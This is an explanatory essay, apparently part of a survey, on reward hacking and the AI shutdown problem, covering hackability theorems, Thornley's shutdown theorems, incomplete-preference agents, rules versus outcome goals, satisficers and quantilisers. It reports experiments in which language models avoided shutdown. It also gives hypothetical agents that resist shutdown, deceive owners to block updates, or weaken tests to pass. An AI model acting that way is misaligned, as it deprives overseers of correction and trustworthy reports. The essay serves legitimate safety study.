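So if the robot cannot randomise, a proxy can leave out a room, or ignore differences between rooms, without ever reversing the true order. If it can randomise, the order can reverse. In the first row, for example, the proxy omits the kitchen. A robot that cleans only the attic with probability 0.5, and otherwise cleans nothing, has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected true reward of 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. The first robot has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward, so the pair is hackable.

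Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies in the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only a constant reward.)

The reason is geometric. For each policy π, let F(s, a) be the number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The expected return is then

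J(π) = Σ R(s, a)·F(s, a)

where R is the reward function and the sum runs over all states and actions. This makes each policy a point in space, with the visit counts as its coordinates, and the return rises steadily in one direction that depends on R.

For the cleaning robot, the coordinates are the probabilities of cleaning each room. The policies fill a solid cube, and the eight policies without randomness are its corners. From any point inside the cube, the robot can move a little in every direction. For each reward function, a flat boundary separates the directions that raise its return from those that lower it. Unless the two reward functions point the same way, some directions raise one return and lower the other. For example, the robot could clean the attic 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 20 points less often, which would raise the proxy return by 0.1 and lower the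 true return by 0.1.

Considering only policies that come close to the highest return doesn't avoid this, because they still fill a small solid region. Limiting randomness doesn't avoid it either, provided that some remains.

With a finite set of policies, there are gaps between the points, so the directions that cause trouble may not lead to any other policy in the set. The proof starts with the true reward and gradually rotates it towards a reward function that reverses some of its rankings. Two policies must tie before their order reverses. A reward function that makes two policies tie but hasn't yet reversed the order of any others is unhackable with respect to the true reward, without being equivalent to it.

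Skalse and colleagues state that such a reward function, with some policies ranked above others, always exists if at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the policies' visit counts, plotted as points, don't all lie on a single line. Two policies, for instance, always lie on a line, so the proxy can only rank them in the right order, rank them in the wrong order or make them tie, and a tie makes the proxy trivial.

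### Why "hackable" is much weaker than "catastrophic"

A pair of reward functions counts as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the loss is small and the agent is unlikely ever to switch between those two policies. The fact that a non-trivial proxy is hackable therefore doesn't show that it is dangerous.

Maximising a hackable proxy can be far better than doing nothing, as the cleaning robot shows. If the true reward is 1 for each of the three rooms cleaned and the proxy omits the kitchen, a robot that maximises the proxy always cleans the attic and the bedroom. Its true reward is at least 2 out of a possible 3, whereas an idle robot gets 0.

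The definition is also symmetric, so the pair is hackable not only if a policy has a high proxy reward and a low true reward, but also if one has a low proxy reward and a high true reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that the second kind of policy is hardly a worry, because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They also cite experiments by Pan and co-authors, who built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

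*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement of unhackability clearly too restrictive, and argues that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from reward functions unrelated to the true one. Comparing fewer policies can make the unhackability test more relevant. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares just two, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired reward. The test then checks whether optimisation has made things worse than the reference, which is much closer to what a designer wants to know.

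*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the definition to an agent with the right reward function but a slightly wrong model of its environment. It proves that reversed rankings are essentially unavoidable for such an agent too when the set of policies is large. Every useful agent has an imperfect model of the world, so a reversed ranking somewhere can't by itself be a sign of catastrophe.

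The constant reward is trivially unhackable with respect to every other reward function because switching policies never raises its return. The agent is therefore free to choose any policy, including the worst.

### A constant reward at every step

A constant reward per step gives constant utility only if the agent can't affect how long it runs. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does, until it stops. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a run of 10 steps has a return of about 9.6 and a run of 1,000 steps has a return of about 100, so the agent has a reason to keep running and to prevent anyone from switching it off. If the reward is −1 per step instead, a run of 10 steps has a return of about −9.6 and stopping immediately has a return of 0, so the agent has a reason to stop at once.

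The designer can restore constant utility by counting the same reward for every step after the agent stops. If nobody specifies this, the steps after shutdown count for 0.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this for AIXI and related agents. AIXI is a theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent that can learn any computable environment, though no real computer could run it. The probabilities it assigns to its possible next observations may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, because an agent that receives no more observations can take no more actions. They prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a state with a reward of 0 that it can never leave.

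If rewards are never negative and some available action has a positive value, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

Subtracting a constant from the rewards can therefore make an agent that avoided shutdown prefer it. Suppose the agent can do a good job for a reward of 0.9 per step or a poor job for 0.2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, these are worth 90 and 20 over an unlimited time, and shutdown is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the good job is worth −10, the poor job −80, and shutdown still 0. The agent still ranks the good job above the poor one, but now ranks shutdown above both. In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that never ends, subtracting a constant doesn't change how the agent ranks its options.

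The analysis is more complicated for agents that have to learn about their environment, because they can't learn from their own deaths. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it gains evidence that its environment is safe. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the risk of death on the course it actually follows approaches zero, whatever the true risk is. It may still believe that some action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

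### Paying an agent to switch off

A reward for shutting down can be given in several ways, which create different incentives. The simplest is a single reward when the agent switches itself off. With a reward of 100 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, switching off now is worth 100, and switching off after 20 steps is worth about 82. The agent has no reason to delay or to care about what happens afterwards.

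This holds as long as the attempt is reliable or the agent can try again. Suppose the switch works only 90 per cent of the time. If the agent can retry at the next step, trying immediately is worth about 99.9, so it has no reason to prepare. If it has only one chance, trying immediately is worth 90, while first spending five steps to raise the chance of success to 99 per cent is worth about 94, so the agent prepares.

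Now suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step it spends switched off. At each of those steps there is a 1 per cent chance that people will restart the agent permanently, after which it gets no reward. Switching off immediately is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. If the agent first spends 20 steps making a restart impossible, its later rewards are worth 100 when it switches off, or about 82 when discounted back to the start. Preventing a restart first would still be worth more than switching off immediately if it took up to 68 steps.

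The table shows how this depends on the horizon and on the consequences of a restart.

| | Switch off now | Spend 20 steps preventing a restart first |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, any restart is permanent | 50 | 82 |
| γ = 0.9, any restart is permanent | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| γ = 0.99, the agent can switch off again one step after a restart | 99 | 82 |

The top row shows the catastrophe argument on a small scale. The agent's only goal is to be off, but it has a reason to act on the world first, because people could restart it. The most reliable way to prevent a restart might be to disable those people. A short horizon or a switch that the agent can always reach removes this reason.

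### An AI whose only goal is to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building useful systems by giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down and then putting obstacles in its way. For example, the designers lock the shutdown button in a safe and let the AI open it after it completes tasks. The goal works as a tripwire, because an AI that learns to hack the safe uses this dangerous ability to switch itself off instead of using it against people.

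Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing. One could define it as the AI's use of computing power falling below some threshold. They also argue that an AI with the goal of shutting down is unlikely to take endless precautions, because it can't keep checking that it is off once it has shut down, whereas an AI that has made 1,000 paperclips can keep recounting them in case it made a mistake.

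They acknowledge that an AI seeking only a temporary shutdown might set up defences beforehand, especially if it had a second goal to pursue after restarting. An AI seeking permanent shutdown would have less reason to do this. Training could also instil a slightly different goal from the intended one. An AI that learned to value pressing the button, rather than the shutdown that follows, would have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. One that learned to maximise the number of shutdowns might want to be restarted as often as possible.

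The best-known objection comes from *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong. If people control the shutdown button, an AI that wants to be off has a reason to manipulate them into pressing it. It might frighten them, or do damage until they give in. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem isn't so serious. They discuss an AI that considers disempowering people before it shuts down, and note that people can always let it shut down immediately. That would limit the damage in any one case, but a policy of giving in would make threats worthwhile.

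### Thornley's theorems

Soares and co-authors wanted an AI that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, rather than one that seeks shutdown. Their corrigible agent also doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' control as it develops.

A designer can try to stop an agent from seeking or resisting shutdown by making both outcomes equally valuable to it, but this tie is as fragile as the one under constant utility. If the agent expects a reward of 40 for continuing to work, the designer can give it 40 for being shut down. But the agent will prefer to stay on if a new job raises the expected reward for working to 41, and prefer to be shut down if a customer cancels and it falls to 39.

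Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, shows how general this difficulty is. He asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In his first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing, or try to cause it, and its choice changes only the probability that somebody presses the button.

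Suppose the shutdown button has a 50 per cent chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 10 per cent if the agent tries to prevent the press, and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. If the agent assigns a utility of 60 to staying on and 40 to shutting down, its expected utility is 50 for leaving the button alone, 58 for trying to prevent the press, and 42 for trying to cause it. The agent therefore tries to prevent the press, and would do so even if staying on had a utility of only 40.01.

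Thornley's first theorem reaches the same conclusion without assuming that the agent assigns numbers to outcomes or maximises expected utility. Its much weaker conditions include that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it prefers a higher chance of something it likes better, and that its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. An agent that meets the conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to get it pressed if it has the opposite preference.

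The second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. According to the third, a patient agent will accept losses early on to control what happens to the button later, and the more patient it is, the larger the losses it will accept. This agrees with the earlier examples of long horizons, though Thornley's result isn't limited to agents that add up rewards.

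Thornley presents the theorems as a guide for designers. To be sure an agent won't interfere with the button, they must be sure it violates at least one of the conditions. He finds no condition that designers can clearly train a useful agent to violate and that would clearly help if violated.

One condition requires the agent to be indifferent between two histories that differ only in what it did to the button, so an agent that objected to tampering in itself would violate it. This condition is very close to premise 2 of the catastrophe argument, that the system scores outcomes.

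### From resisting shutdown to causing a catastrophe

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theorems don't show what an argument for catastrophe needs, which is that an agent would resist shutdown when people have asked it to stop and its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. Thornley's first theorem is about agents that nobody has asked to stop.

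A request could change the agent's beliefs. Suppose staying on is worth 60 to the agent and shutting down is worth 40, but an emphatic request convinces it that staying on carries a 5 per cent chance of a disaster worth −1,000. Staying on is now worth only 7, so the agent prefers to shut down. A request could also change what the agent values about its own history, since an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying and ignoring them. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

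Both replies depend on the agent's goal giving some weight to disasters or to people's wishes. If it gives them none, the agent learns from the request that people are about to press the button, but has no reason to let them. Thorstad accepts this, and says that anyone who expects an agent to care about neither must argue for it. He adds that failing to do everything people want is very different from causing their extinction. Thornley's theorems, like the theorem on keeping options open, therefore need a separate argument that the agent's proxy is bad.

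Some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, though in harmless settings. Thorstad describes a study in which Schlatter and co-authors gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. With an instruction to allow shutdown, the rates were 2 per cent for o3, 0 for GPT-5 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2 per cent. A team at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models.

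These results fit an agent that puts its task first until somebody makes the priorities clear. They are weak evidence about catastrophes, since only some mathematics problems were at stake. *ShutdownMod* (2026) can be used to test more varied situations. It inserts a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work, lets the agent check that the request is genuine, and tests whether the agent stops.

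### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's own later proposal drops the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. It relies on the difference between being indifferent and lacking a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will prefer whichever one gets a £10 pay rise, but someone who has no preference because the jobs are hard to compare may still have none after the rise.

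The proposal is to train agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers earning 41 to earning 40 if both histories last 100 steps, but has no preference between either history and one in which it shuts down after 10 steps. The prospect of earning slightly more therefore doesn't give it a reason to avoid shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses incomplete preferences to address the shutdown problem, and requires that preferences about what the machine should do be independent of preferences about shutdown.

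Thorstad describes how Cullen and co-authors trained reinforcement learning agents to behave in this way. In a small grid world, an agent collects coins and can move onto a button that makes the game last longer. Training rewards the agent for choosing at random between the possible game lengths and for collecting as many coins as it can within whichever length results. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

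Thorstad objects that a longer run is often better for good reasons. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 10 in a long one. An ordinary agent extends the game and gets 10, while an agent that makes each length equally likely averages 5.5. If the long game contained 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5. Cullen and co-authors' measure of usefulness gives both agents the maximum score, because it compares each game only with the best possible game of the same length. Thorstad reports that they know their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

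Even if this training works perfectly, it doesn't correct a bad proxy. For any given length, the agent still maximises its score, so it could do all the damage that a flawed goal allows before anyone presses the button. But the training does let people replace the proxy once they notice the flaw.

### Adding a useful task

The simplest shutdown goals are safe because they require little. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes the agent with negative rewards as fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts itself down instead of working. Martin and colleagues suggest using such an agent as a tripwire that destroys itself once it becomes competent enough, but they warn that an agent trying to destroy itself is dangerous unless it has a safe way to do so.

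A designer who wants some work done has to add a reward for it, and that reward competes with the one for shutting down. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.99 gets a single reward of 10 for switching off. If its task gives 0.05 per step, working forever is worth 5, so it switches off immediately and does nothing useful. If the task gives 0.2 per step, working forever is worth 20, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. At exactly 0.1 per step, it is indifferent, and the smallest change in either reward makes it prefer one option.

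Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about agents in unfamiliar situations. If shutting down is optimal for such an agent, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any state the agent could keep returning to instead. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of these other states is enough to make a far-sighted agent avoid shutdown.

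Goldstein and Robinson avoid this competition by making the agent complete its tasks before it can shut down. But a person or program must then decide when a task is complete, and that decision is a proxy for the task. A coding agent that may shut down once its software passes the tests has an incentive to make the tests easier, or to threaten whoever runs them. Unlike an agent that maximises its score for ever, it has no use for the world once it is off, so any harm must come from how it reaches shutdown. Discounting gives it a reason to finish sooner, and the quickest way to pass the tests may not be the safest.

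## Goals that judge actions instead of outcomes

An action-scoring goal scores an act in a given situation regardless of its consequences. For example, "don't lie" is an action-scoring goal, while "bring about a world with few lies" is an outcome-scoring one. Thornley's first theorem would not apply to an agent with an action-scoring goal against tampering with its shutdown button.

### Why the theorems need outcomes

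The catastrophe theorems assume the system is free to choose how it reaches its goal. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot gives up beauty because this frees resources it can use to reach a state with more happiness. If its goal scored the act of giving up beauty and not the resulting state, the extra happiness would give the robot no reason to give up beauty.

Marklund and colleagues explain their information theorem with a toy case in which a goal that scores outcomes needs about 4,000 bits of information about people's values before half of the agent's choices are safe. A goal that instead gives 1 for following the first policy on a fixed list, and 0 for anything else, needs no such information, yet its expected value is 0.6. The agent can always follow that policy, so the designer doesn't need to list alternatives, and the agent gains nothing from its detailed knowledge of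 the environment.

It is easy to write an action-scoring goal that escapes the theorem, but much harder to write one that makes an agent useful. Marklund and colleagues note that a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. To score actions instead, the designer has to know, or find someone who knows, which actions are good.

### Copying, forbidding and approving

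To train a system to imitate people, the designer usually records a situation h and the act a that a person took in it. The system assigns a probability q(a | h) to that act, and its score is log q(a | h). Suppose that people who find a certain fault repair it 90 per cent of the time and report it 10 per cent of the time. A system that assigns the same probabilities scores about −0.33 on average (using natural logarithms), while one that assigns 99 per cent to repairing scores about −0.47. An outcome maximiser would work out which act led to the better result and choose it every time, but doing so would not improve the imitator's score.

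Imitators make mistakes, but their training doesn't steer them towards the harmful ones. In the earlier example of a world with a million states and one wrong score, a strong maximiser goes straight to the state with the error. An imitator with a one-in-a-million chance of doing something bizarre doesn't seek out that act, so it stays rare. The imitator also copies people's faults about as often as people commit them. Since people often pursue outcomes, a good imitator will reproduce their scheming too.

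A prohibition instead rules out certain acts. It rarely determines which of the remaining acts a system should choose, so designers usually combine it with another goal. If that goal scores outcomes and the system maximises it, the catastrophe argument still applies to the acts the prohibition allows. For example, a grid agent that may not edit the simulator can still loosen the safety thresholds on the real equipment.

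An overseer can also score each action before anyone knows its results, as in MONA. But an agent that searches a million proposals for the one with the highest approval will probably find one that the overseer rates highly by mistake. The premise that the system scores outcomes no longer holds, but the agent is still maximising an imperfect proxy.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

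Rohin Shah gave a simple reason in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) why the catastrophe argument can't literally cover every possible goal, although it is sometimes stated as if it did.

Shah was responding to reasoning that starts from coherence arguments. According to these arguments, an agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. People could hardly expect to notice such failures in a superintelligent agent, since the agent could notice them too. So they should think of it as maximising expected utility, and many people agree that expected utility maximisers are dangerous.

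Shah replied that any policy can be described as maximising a utility function. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 if it wouldn't. The policy then scores 1 at every step, and no other policy scores as much. His best-known example is a robot that only twitches. It perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 for each of those twitches, yet it gathers no resources and doesn't resist being switched off.

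If the robot can affect how long it runs, its behaviour may not maximise the sum of its scores. Suppose somebody will switch it off after 10 steps, but it could spend one step blocking the switch and then twitch for another 999. At 1 point per twitch, twitching until shutdown scores 10 and blocking the switch scores 999. The robot never blocks the switch, so it doesn't maximise the sum. One fix is to give no further score after the first departure from the policy. Another is to score whole histories, giving 1 to the history the robot actually produces and 0 to all others.

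Unlike a robot that just twitches, one that tries to twitch as often as possible has a reason to guard its power supply. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, reports that he agrees the second robot would be dangerous.

### Which utility functions count?

The same reply defends the link between maximising utility and pursuing a goal by limiting it to systems that are easiest to predict as maximisers. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over could predict the twitching robot. A program that modelled the whole world and searched for the act most likely to produce the consequences of twitching would be longer and no more accurate. By contrast, calculating a chess program's next move by hand from its code would take far too long, so it is better to ask which move would help it win.

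Shah answered below the reply that this criterion is too broad, because many people predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things, yet there is no risk of laptops taking over. He still considered the reply compatible with his aim of getting people to base arguments about risk on goal-directed behaviour and not on utility maximisation alone.

The reply adds that the same utility function can describe a harmless device and motivate a dangerous one. Suppose somebody wrote out the twitching robot's future as an extremely detailed description of the world, without mentioning the robot's twitches, and gave a capable maximiser the goal of making that description true. The maximiser would have good reasons to acquire computing power and avoid being switched off too early. The danger depends on whether the system chooses its actions by searching for ways to raise the score.

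We could also restrict what the utility function may depend on. Suppose a robot pays one cent to swap a red card for a blue one, another to swap blue for green, and a third to swap green for red. It ends with the card it started with and three cents less. If utility depends only on the robot's final holdings, and more money is better, these trades can't maximise it. But if utility can depend on the whole history, the trades maximise a function that assigns 1 to this history and 0 to every other.

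The coherence argument rules out almost no behaviour if utility functions can range over whole histories. As Shah points out, in a world without chance the axioms require little more than transitive preferences, and a system can satisfy them by ranking the history it chose above all others. The argument is informative if utility functions range only over final states, such as final holdings, but that restriction assumes that the system scores outcomes, which is premise 2 of the catastrophe argument.

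That assumption may well be true of particular systems. If designers grade a system on its results, paying three cents to get back to the same card will usually lower its grade, and training will discourage it. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends a connection weaker than strict implication. Such pressure could make outcome-scoring goals common among capable systems, but it wouldn't make the catastrophe argument true of all goals.

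### What a summed reward can't express

Reward functions are much less flexible than utility functions over histories. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023), Skalse and Abate study rewards that depend only on the current state and action and are summed with discounting. If a task is defined as a single desired policy, and that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, some reward function makes it optimal. But training rarely finds the best policy, so they prefer a stricter definition, which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly.

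Abel and co-authors (2021) studied tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each type, they found at least one task that no Markov reward function can express.

Turning the same way at two crossings is a simple task of this sort. Suppose left earns a and right earns b at the first crossing, and left earns c and right earns d at the second. The two good routes earn a + c and b + d, and the two bad ones earn a + d and b + c. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the good routes can't both earn more than the bad ones. The designer could solve this by including the first turn in the state.

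Skalse and Abate give a different example, the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to go back, so whether it obeys depends on what it could do, while an ordinary reward depends only on what it does. In a building with known exits, the designer could list all the rooms with no way back and attach a penalty to each. But going through a one-way door breaks the instruction only if the building has no other exit. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function can rank the policies correctly in every environment, unless the task doesn't depend on what is possible.

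They also prove that a single reward can combine several rewards only as a weighted sum, which excludes almost all strict priorities. Suppose a robot takes a dangerous short cut with probability p and does some useful work with probability q. If avoiding the short cut has absolute priority, a lower p is always better, whatever happens to q. A weighted sum instead gives the robot a score of q − W·p. With W = 1,000, a robot that never takes the short cut and never works scores 0, while one with p = 0.0005 and q = 1 scores 0.5. The second robot therefore ranks higher under the weighted sum, but lower under the strict priority. Raising W doesn't fix this, because the two rankings still differ when p is small enough. However, the best policy under both goals is to never take the short cut and always work.

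Most goals that can't be written as a sum of rewards are exempt only from the proofs that assume such a sum. The theorems about omitted features and about the information in a proxy use scores assigned directly to states or outcomes, so they don't need a sum. For example, Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, none of the standard risk-averse versions of a return is itself the return of a reward function. But in a deterministic world, a risk-averse version of a proxy has the same best outcome as the original proxy, so optimising it reduces any omitted features just as much.

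The instruction about returning to the start doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. An agent that had to keep its way back open could seize the road so that other people couldn't close it. A robot whose goal was an unbroken run of clean days, which a reward on each day's state can't express, might lock the owner out of the room.

### One lie now or five later

Turning a rule into a score can change a goal that judges actions into one that judges outcomes. Suppose an AI sales assistant learns that its owner will install an update tomorrow, and that the updated assistant will tell customers five lies. It can prevent the update by telling the owner one lie today.

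| Goal | If it lies today | If it tells the truth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise its lies over all time | 1 lie | 5 lies | Lie |
| Lose a million points per lie, added up over time | −1 million | −5 million | Lie |
| Don't lie now | Breaks the rule | Keeps the rule | Tell the truth |

A larger penalty doesn't change the choice, because it multiplies both totals. Giving honesty absolute priority over sales doesn't change it either, if honesty still means minimising the total number of lies. The rule against lying in the present does forbid the lie, because it doesn't count tomorrow's lies.

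The summed goal also gives the assistant a reason to resist people who want to change that goal, and to deceive them to protect it. If the assistant cares about nothing else, switching itself off may be better still, since it would then tell no more lies. If the score includes lies told by anybody, the assistant has a reason to control what everyone else says, and the catastrophe argument applies in full.

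Discounting weakens this effect. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the assistant will lie now to prevent five lies up to 160 steps later, and with γ = 0.9, up to 15 steps later. If it can tell at most five lies in a step and γ is below 1/6, all the future lies it could prevent count for less than one lie now. The summed penalty and the rule then lead to the same choice in this example. So a rule can have a utility function over histories, as Shah's construction implies, but the function has to give each act enough weight that nothing later can outweigh it.

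Writing a goal as rules therefore doesn't guarantee that it scores actions. Marklund and colleagues say one way to produce a proxy that scores outcomes is to derive a reward function from a constitution, a document of principles meant to make a system helpful, harmless and honest. If the designer uses these principles to score whole records of what happened, the system can break them now to get a better record later.

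### Loopholes, conflicts and paralysis

Deontology is a family of moral theories that judge acts by duties and prohibitions. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that advanced systems governed by standard versions of deontology needn't be especially safe. He accepts that it looks like an attractive model for AI, since it is popular, comparatively easy to formalise, and committed to avoiding harm. *Safe AI and moral AI*, a companion essay, distinguishes a moral system, whose decisions follow well-chosen ethical norms, from a safe one, whose decisions don't unduly harm or endanger people. The essay gives priority to avoiding large-scale harm when the two conflict. They could conflict over self-defence, for example, since many moral codes permit it and a system that applied this permission to itself might use force against someone trying to switch it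 off.

Rules are also proxies. A system that never states a falsehood can still mislead a buyer by showing only the favourable test results. Rules that work for people may also depend on human limits. For example, nobody needed a rule against one person running 10,000 companies at once, because no one could do it. Adding more rules helps less than one might expect if the system searches for gaps. If each of three independent rules blocks 90 per cent of harmful plans, one harmful plan in 1,000 gets past all three, so a maximiser that considers a million harmful plans still has about 1,000 to choose from.

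A defender can reply that the search causes the trouble here, not the rules. Someone who never lies, and has little to gain by misleading anybody, isn't dangerous just because the rule against lying has gaps. This is a good defence of imitation, or of a rule combined with a modest task, but it doesn't help if the rule is the only thing restraining a powerful outcome maximiser.

Imitation has the opposite weakness, because a system will find it hard to learn from people how to do what no person can do. An imitator could still be very useful, since it might work faster and more cheaply than people and combine skills that no one person has. But designers who want better results than people achieve will be tempted to score the system on its results, which brings back the outcome goal even if they keep the system close to the human behaviour it imitates.

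Rules can also conflict, although prohibitions alone can't as long as doing nothing is always allowed. A hospital system that must never lie and never reveal a patient's records can obey both rules by refusing to answer. Adding a rule that requires action, such as a duty to warn people of danger, creates a conflict when the warning would reveal a record.

Paralysis is the harder problem. A rule against any act with any chance of killing someone would forbid driving an ambulance. If the designer instead permits risks of up to one in a million per act, a system that performs 100,000 such acts a day could kill someone every ten days on average without breaking the rule. The designer could limit the total risk, but a total over time has the same flaw as the total number of lies, since the system may take a forbidden risk now to avoid larger ones later.

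Defenders of absolute constraints don't have to believe that deontology is the correct moral theory. They may think it right in principle to kill one person to save five, and still want a machine never to do it, because the machine could be wrong about the facts. Suppose killing saves four lives on balance when the machine's judgement is correct, and kills one person for nothing when it isn't. The prohibition then saves lives on average if the machine is right less than one time in five. Uncertainty about morality supports the same policy, most strongly where the violation would be severe and the expected benefit small.

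A strict rule can also help with shutdown. An agent that follows a rule against touching its shutdown button doesn't weigh doing so against finishing its job, so the rule avoids the fragile balance between a reward for working and a reward for being shut down. But the rule covers only the acts that somebody thought to forbid, and an agent that still wants to finish the job may persuade a person to disconnect the button instead.

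## Systems that stop short of full maximisation

Another approach is to keep the imperfect proxy but weaken premise 3 of the catastrophe argument, that the system maximises the proxy or comes close. The designer can cap the score, accept any policy that is good enough, or limit how far the system may depart from ordinary behaviour.

### Bounded targets

A factory system that maximises its output always has a reason to make another item. Its designer could instead ask for exactly 100 items, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for anything else. But the system can't be certain how many items it has made, so it maximises its expected score by maximising the probability that there are exactly 100. If one count leaves it 99 per cent sure, a second might raise this to 99.9 per cent, and a guard on the warehouse to 99.99 per cent. Each gain is smaller than the last, but nothing in the goal penalises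 the extra steps. If people might remove an item or switch the system off too early, stopping them also raises the probability.

Asking a system for *at least* 100 items can also lead to overproduction. Suppose one item in ten is faulty, the system can't tell which, and it scores 1 if at least 100 are sound. If it makes 100 items, its chance of success is about 0.003 per cent. With 120 it is 99.2 per cent, and with 130 it is 99.9996 per cent. Each extra item raises the chance slightly, so a perfect maximiser would go on making more.

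Bounding the score removes some extreme trades. In the example of happiness and beauty, where the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, the robot gives up its last two units of beauty to raise happiness from 4 to 4.25. If its score stops rising at 4, it gains nothing from this trade and can leave beauty at 2, for a true utility of 6. But letting beauty fall to zero would score the same, so the result depends on how the robot breaks ties. If the robot can't measure happiness exactly, it will aim above 4 to be safe, and aiming for 4.2 leaves room for only about 0.7 units of beauty.

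Penalising effort gives the system a reason to stop. Suppose each count carries a penalty of 0.001 and removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. If a second count adds 0.009 to the expected score before the penalty, a third adds only 0.0009, so the system counts twice. But the penalty has to cover everything people care about. If it covers electricity use but not harm to people, the least penalised way to become more certain may be a harmful one.

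The target could also be an average, as in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024). A system that has to make 100 items on average gains nothing by making sure it produces exactly 100, since an even chance of 90 or 110 also meets the target. However, harmful policies can meet the target too.

### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any policy whose expected score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.99 in the example of the faulty items, making 120 is enough. But making 130 or a million is also acceptable, so the threshold allows the moderate policy but doesn't ensure that the system chooses it.

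A satisficer's behaviour therefore depends on how it chooses among the acceptable policies. If it considers ordinary policies first and takes the first acceptable one, it will probably do something ordinary. But it might instead build a maximiser to pursue the goal for it. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes this as an obvious objection to satisficing, since maximising can be an extremely effective way to reach a threshold.

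The threshold also has to be low enough. In the earlier world with a million states, the proxy correctly gives 0.9 to every state but one, but mistakenly gives 1 to the worst. A satisficer that picks at random among states scoring at least 0.9 picks the worst state one time in a million. With a threshold of 0.95, it picks the worst state every time.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper adds the missing selection rule. Her quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and picks among them at random in proportion to their base probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that the base distribution could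 produce.

Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it, and c(a) its cost to people, which must never be negative. The kept actions have a total base probability of q, so rescaling them to add up to 1 multiplies each probability by 1/q. The other actions get a probability of zero. (An action on the boundary may be only partly included, which makes its probability smaller still.) Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

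Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ D(a)·c(a)

A quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. If the base distribution is the behaviour of a person who would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would cause one at most one time in ten thousand. The risk reaches this limit only if all the disastrous actions have proxy scores in the top 1 per cent.

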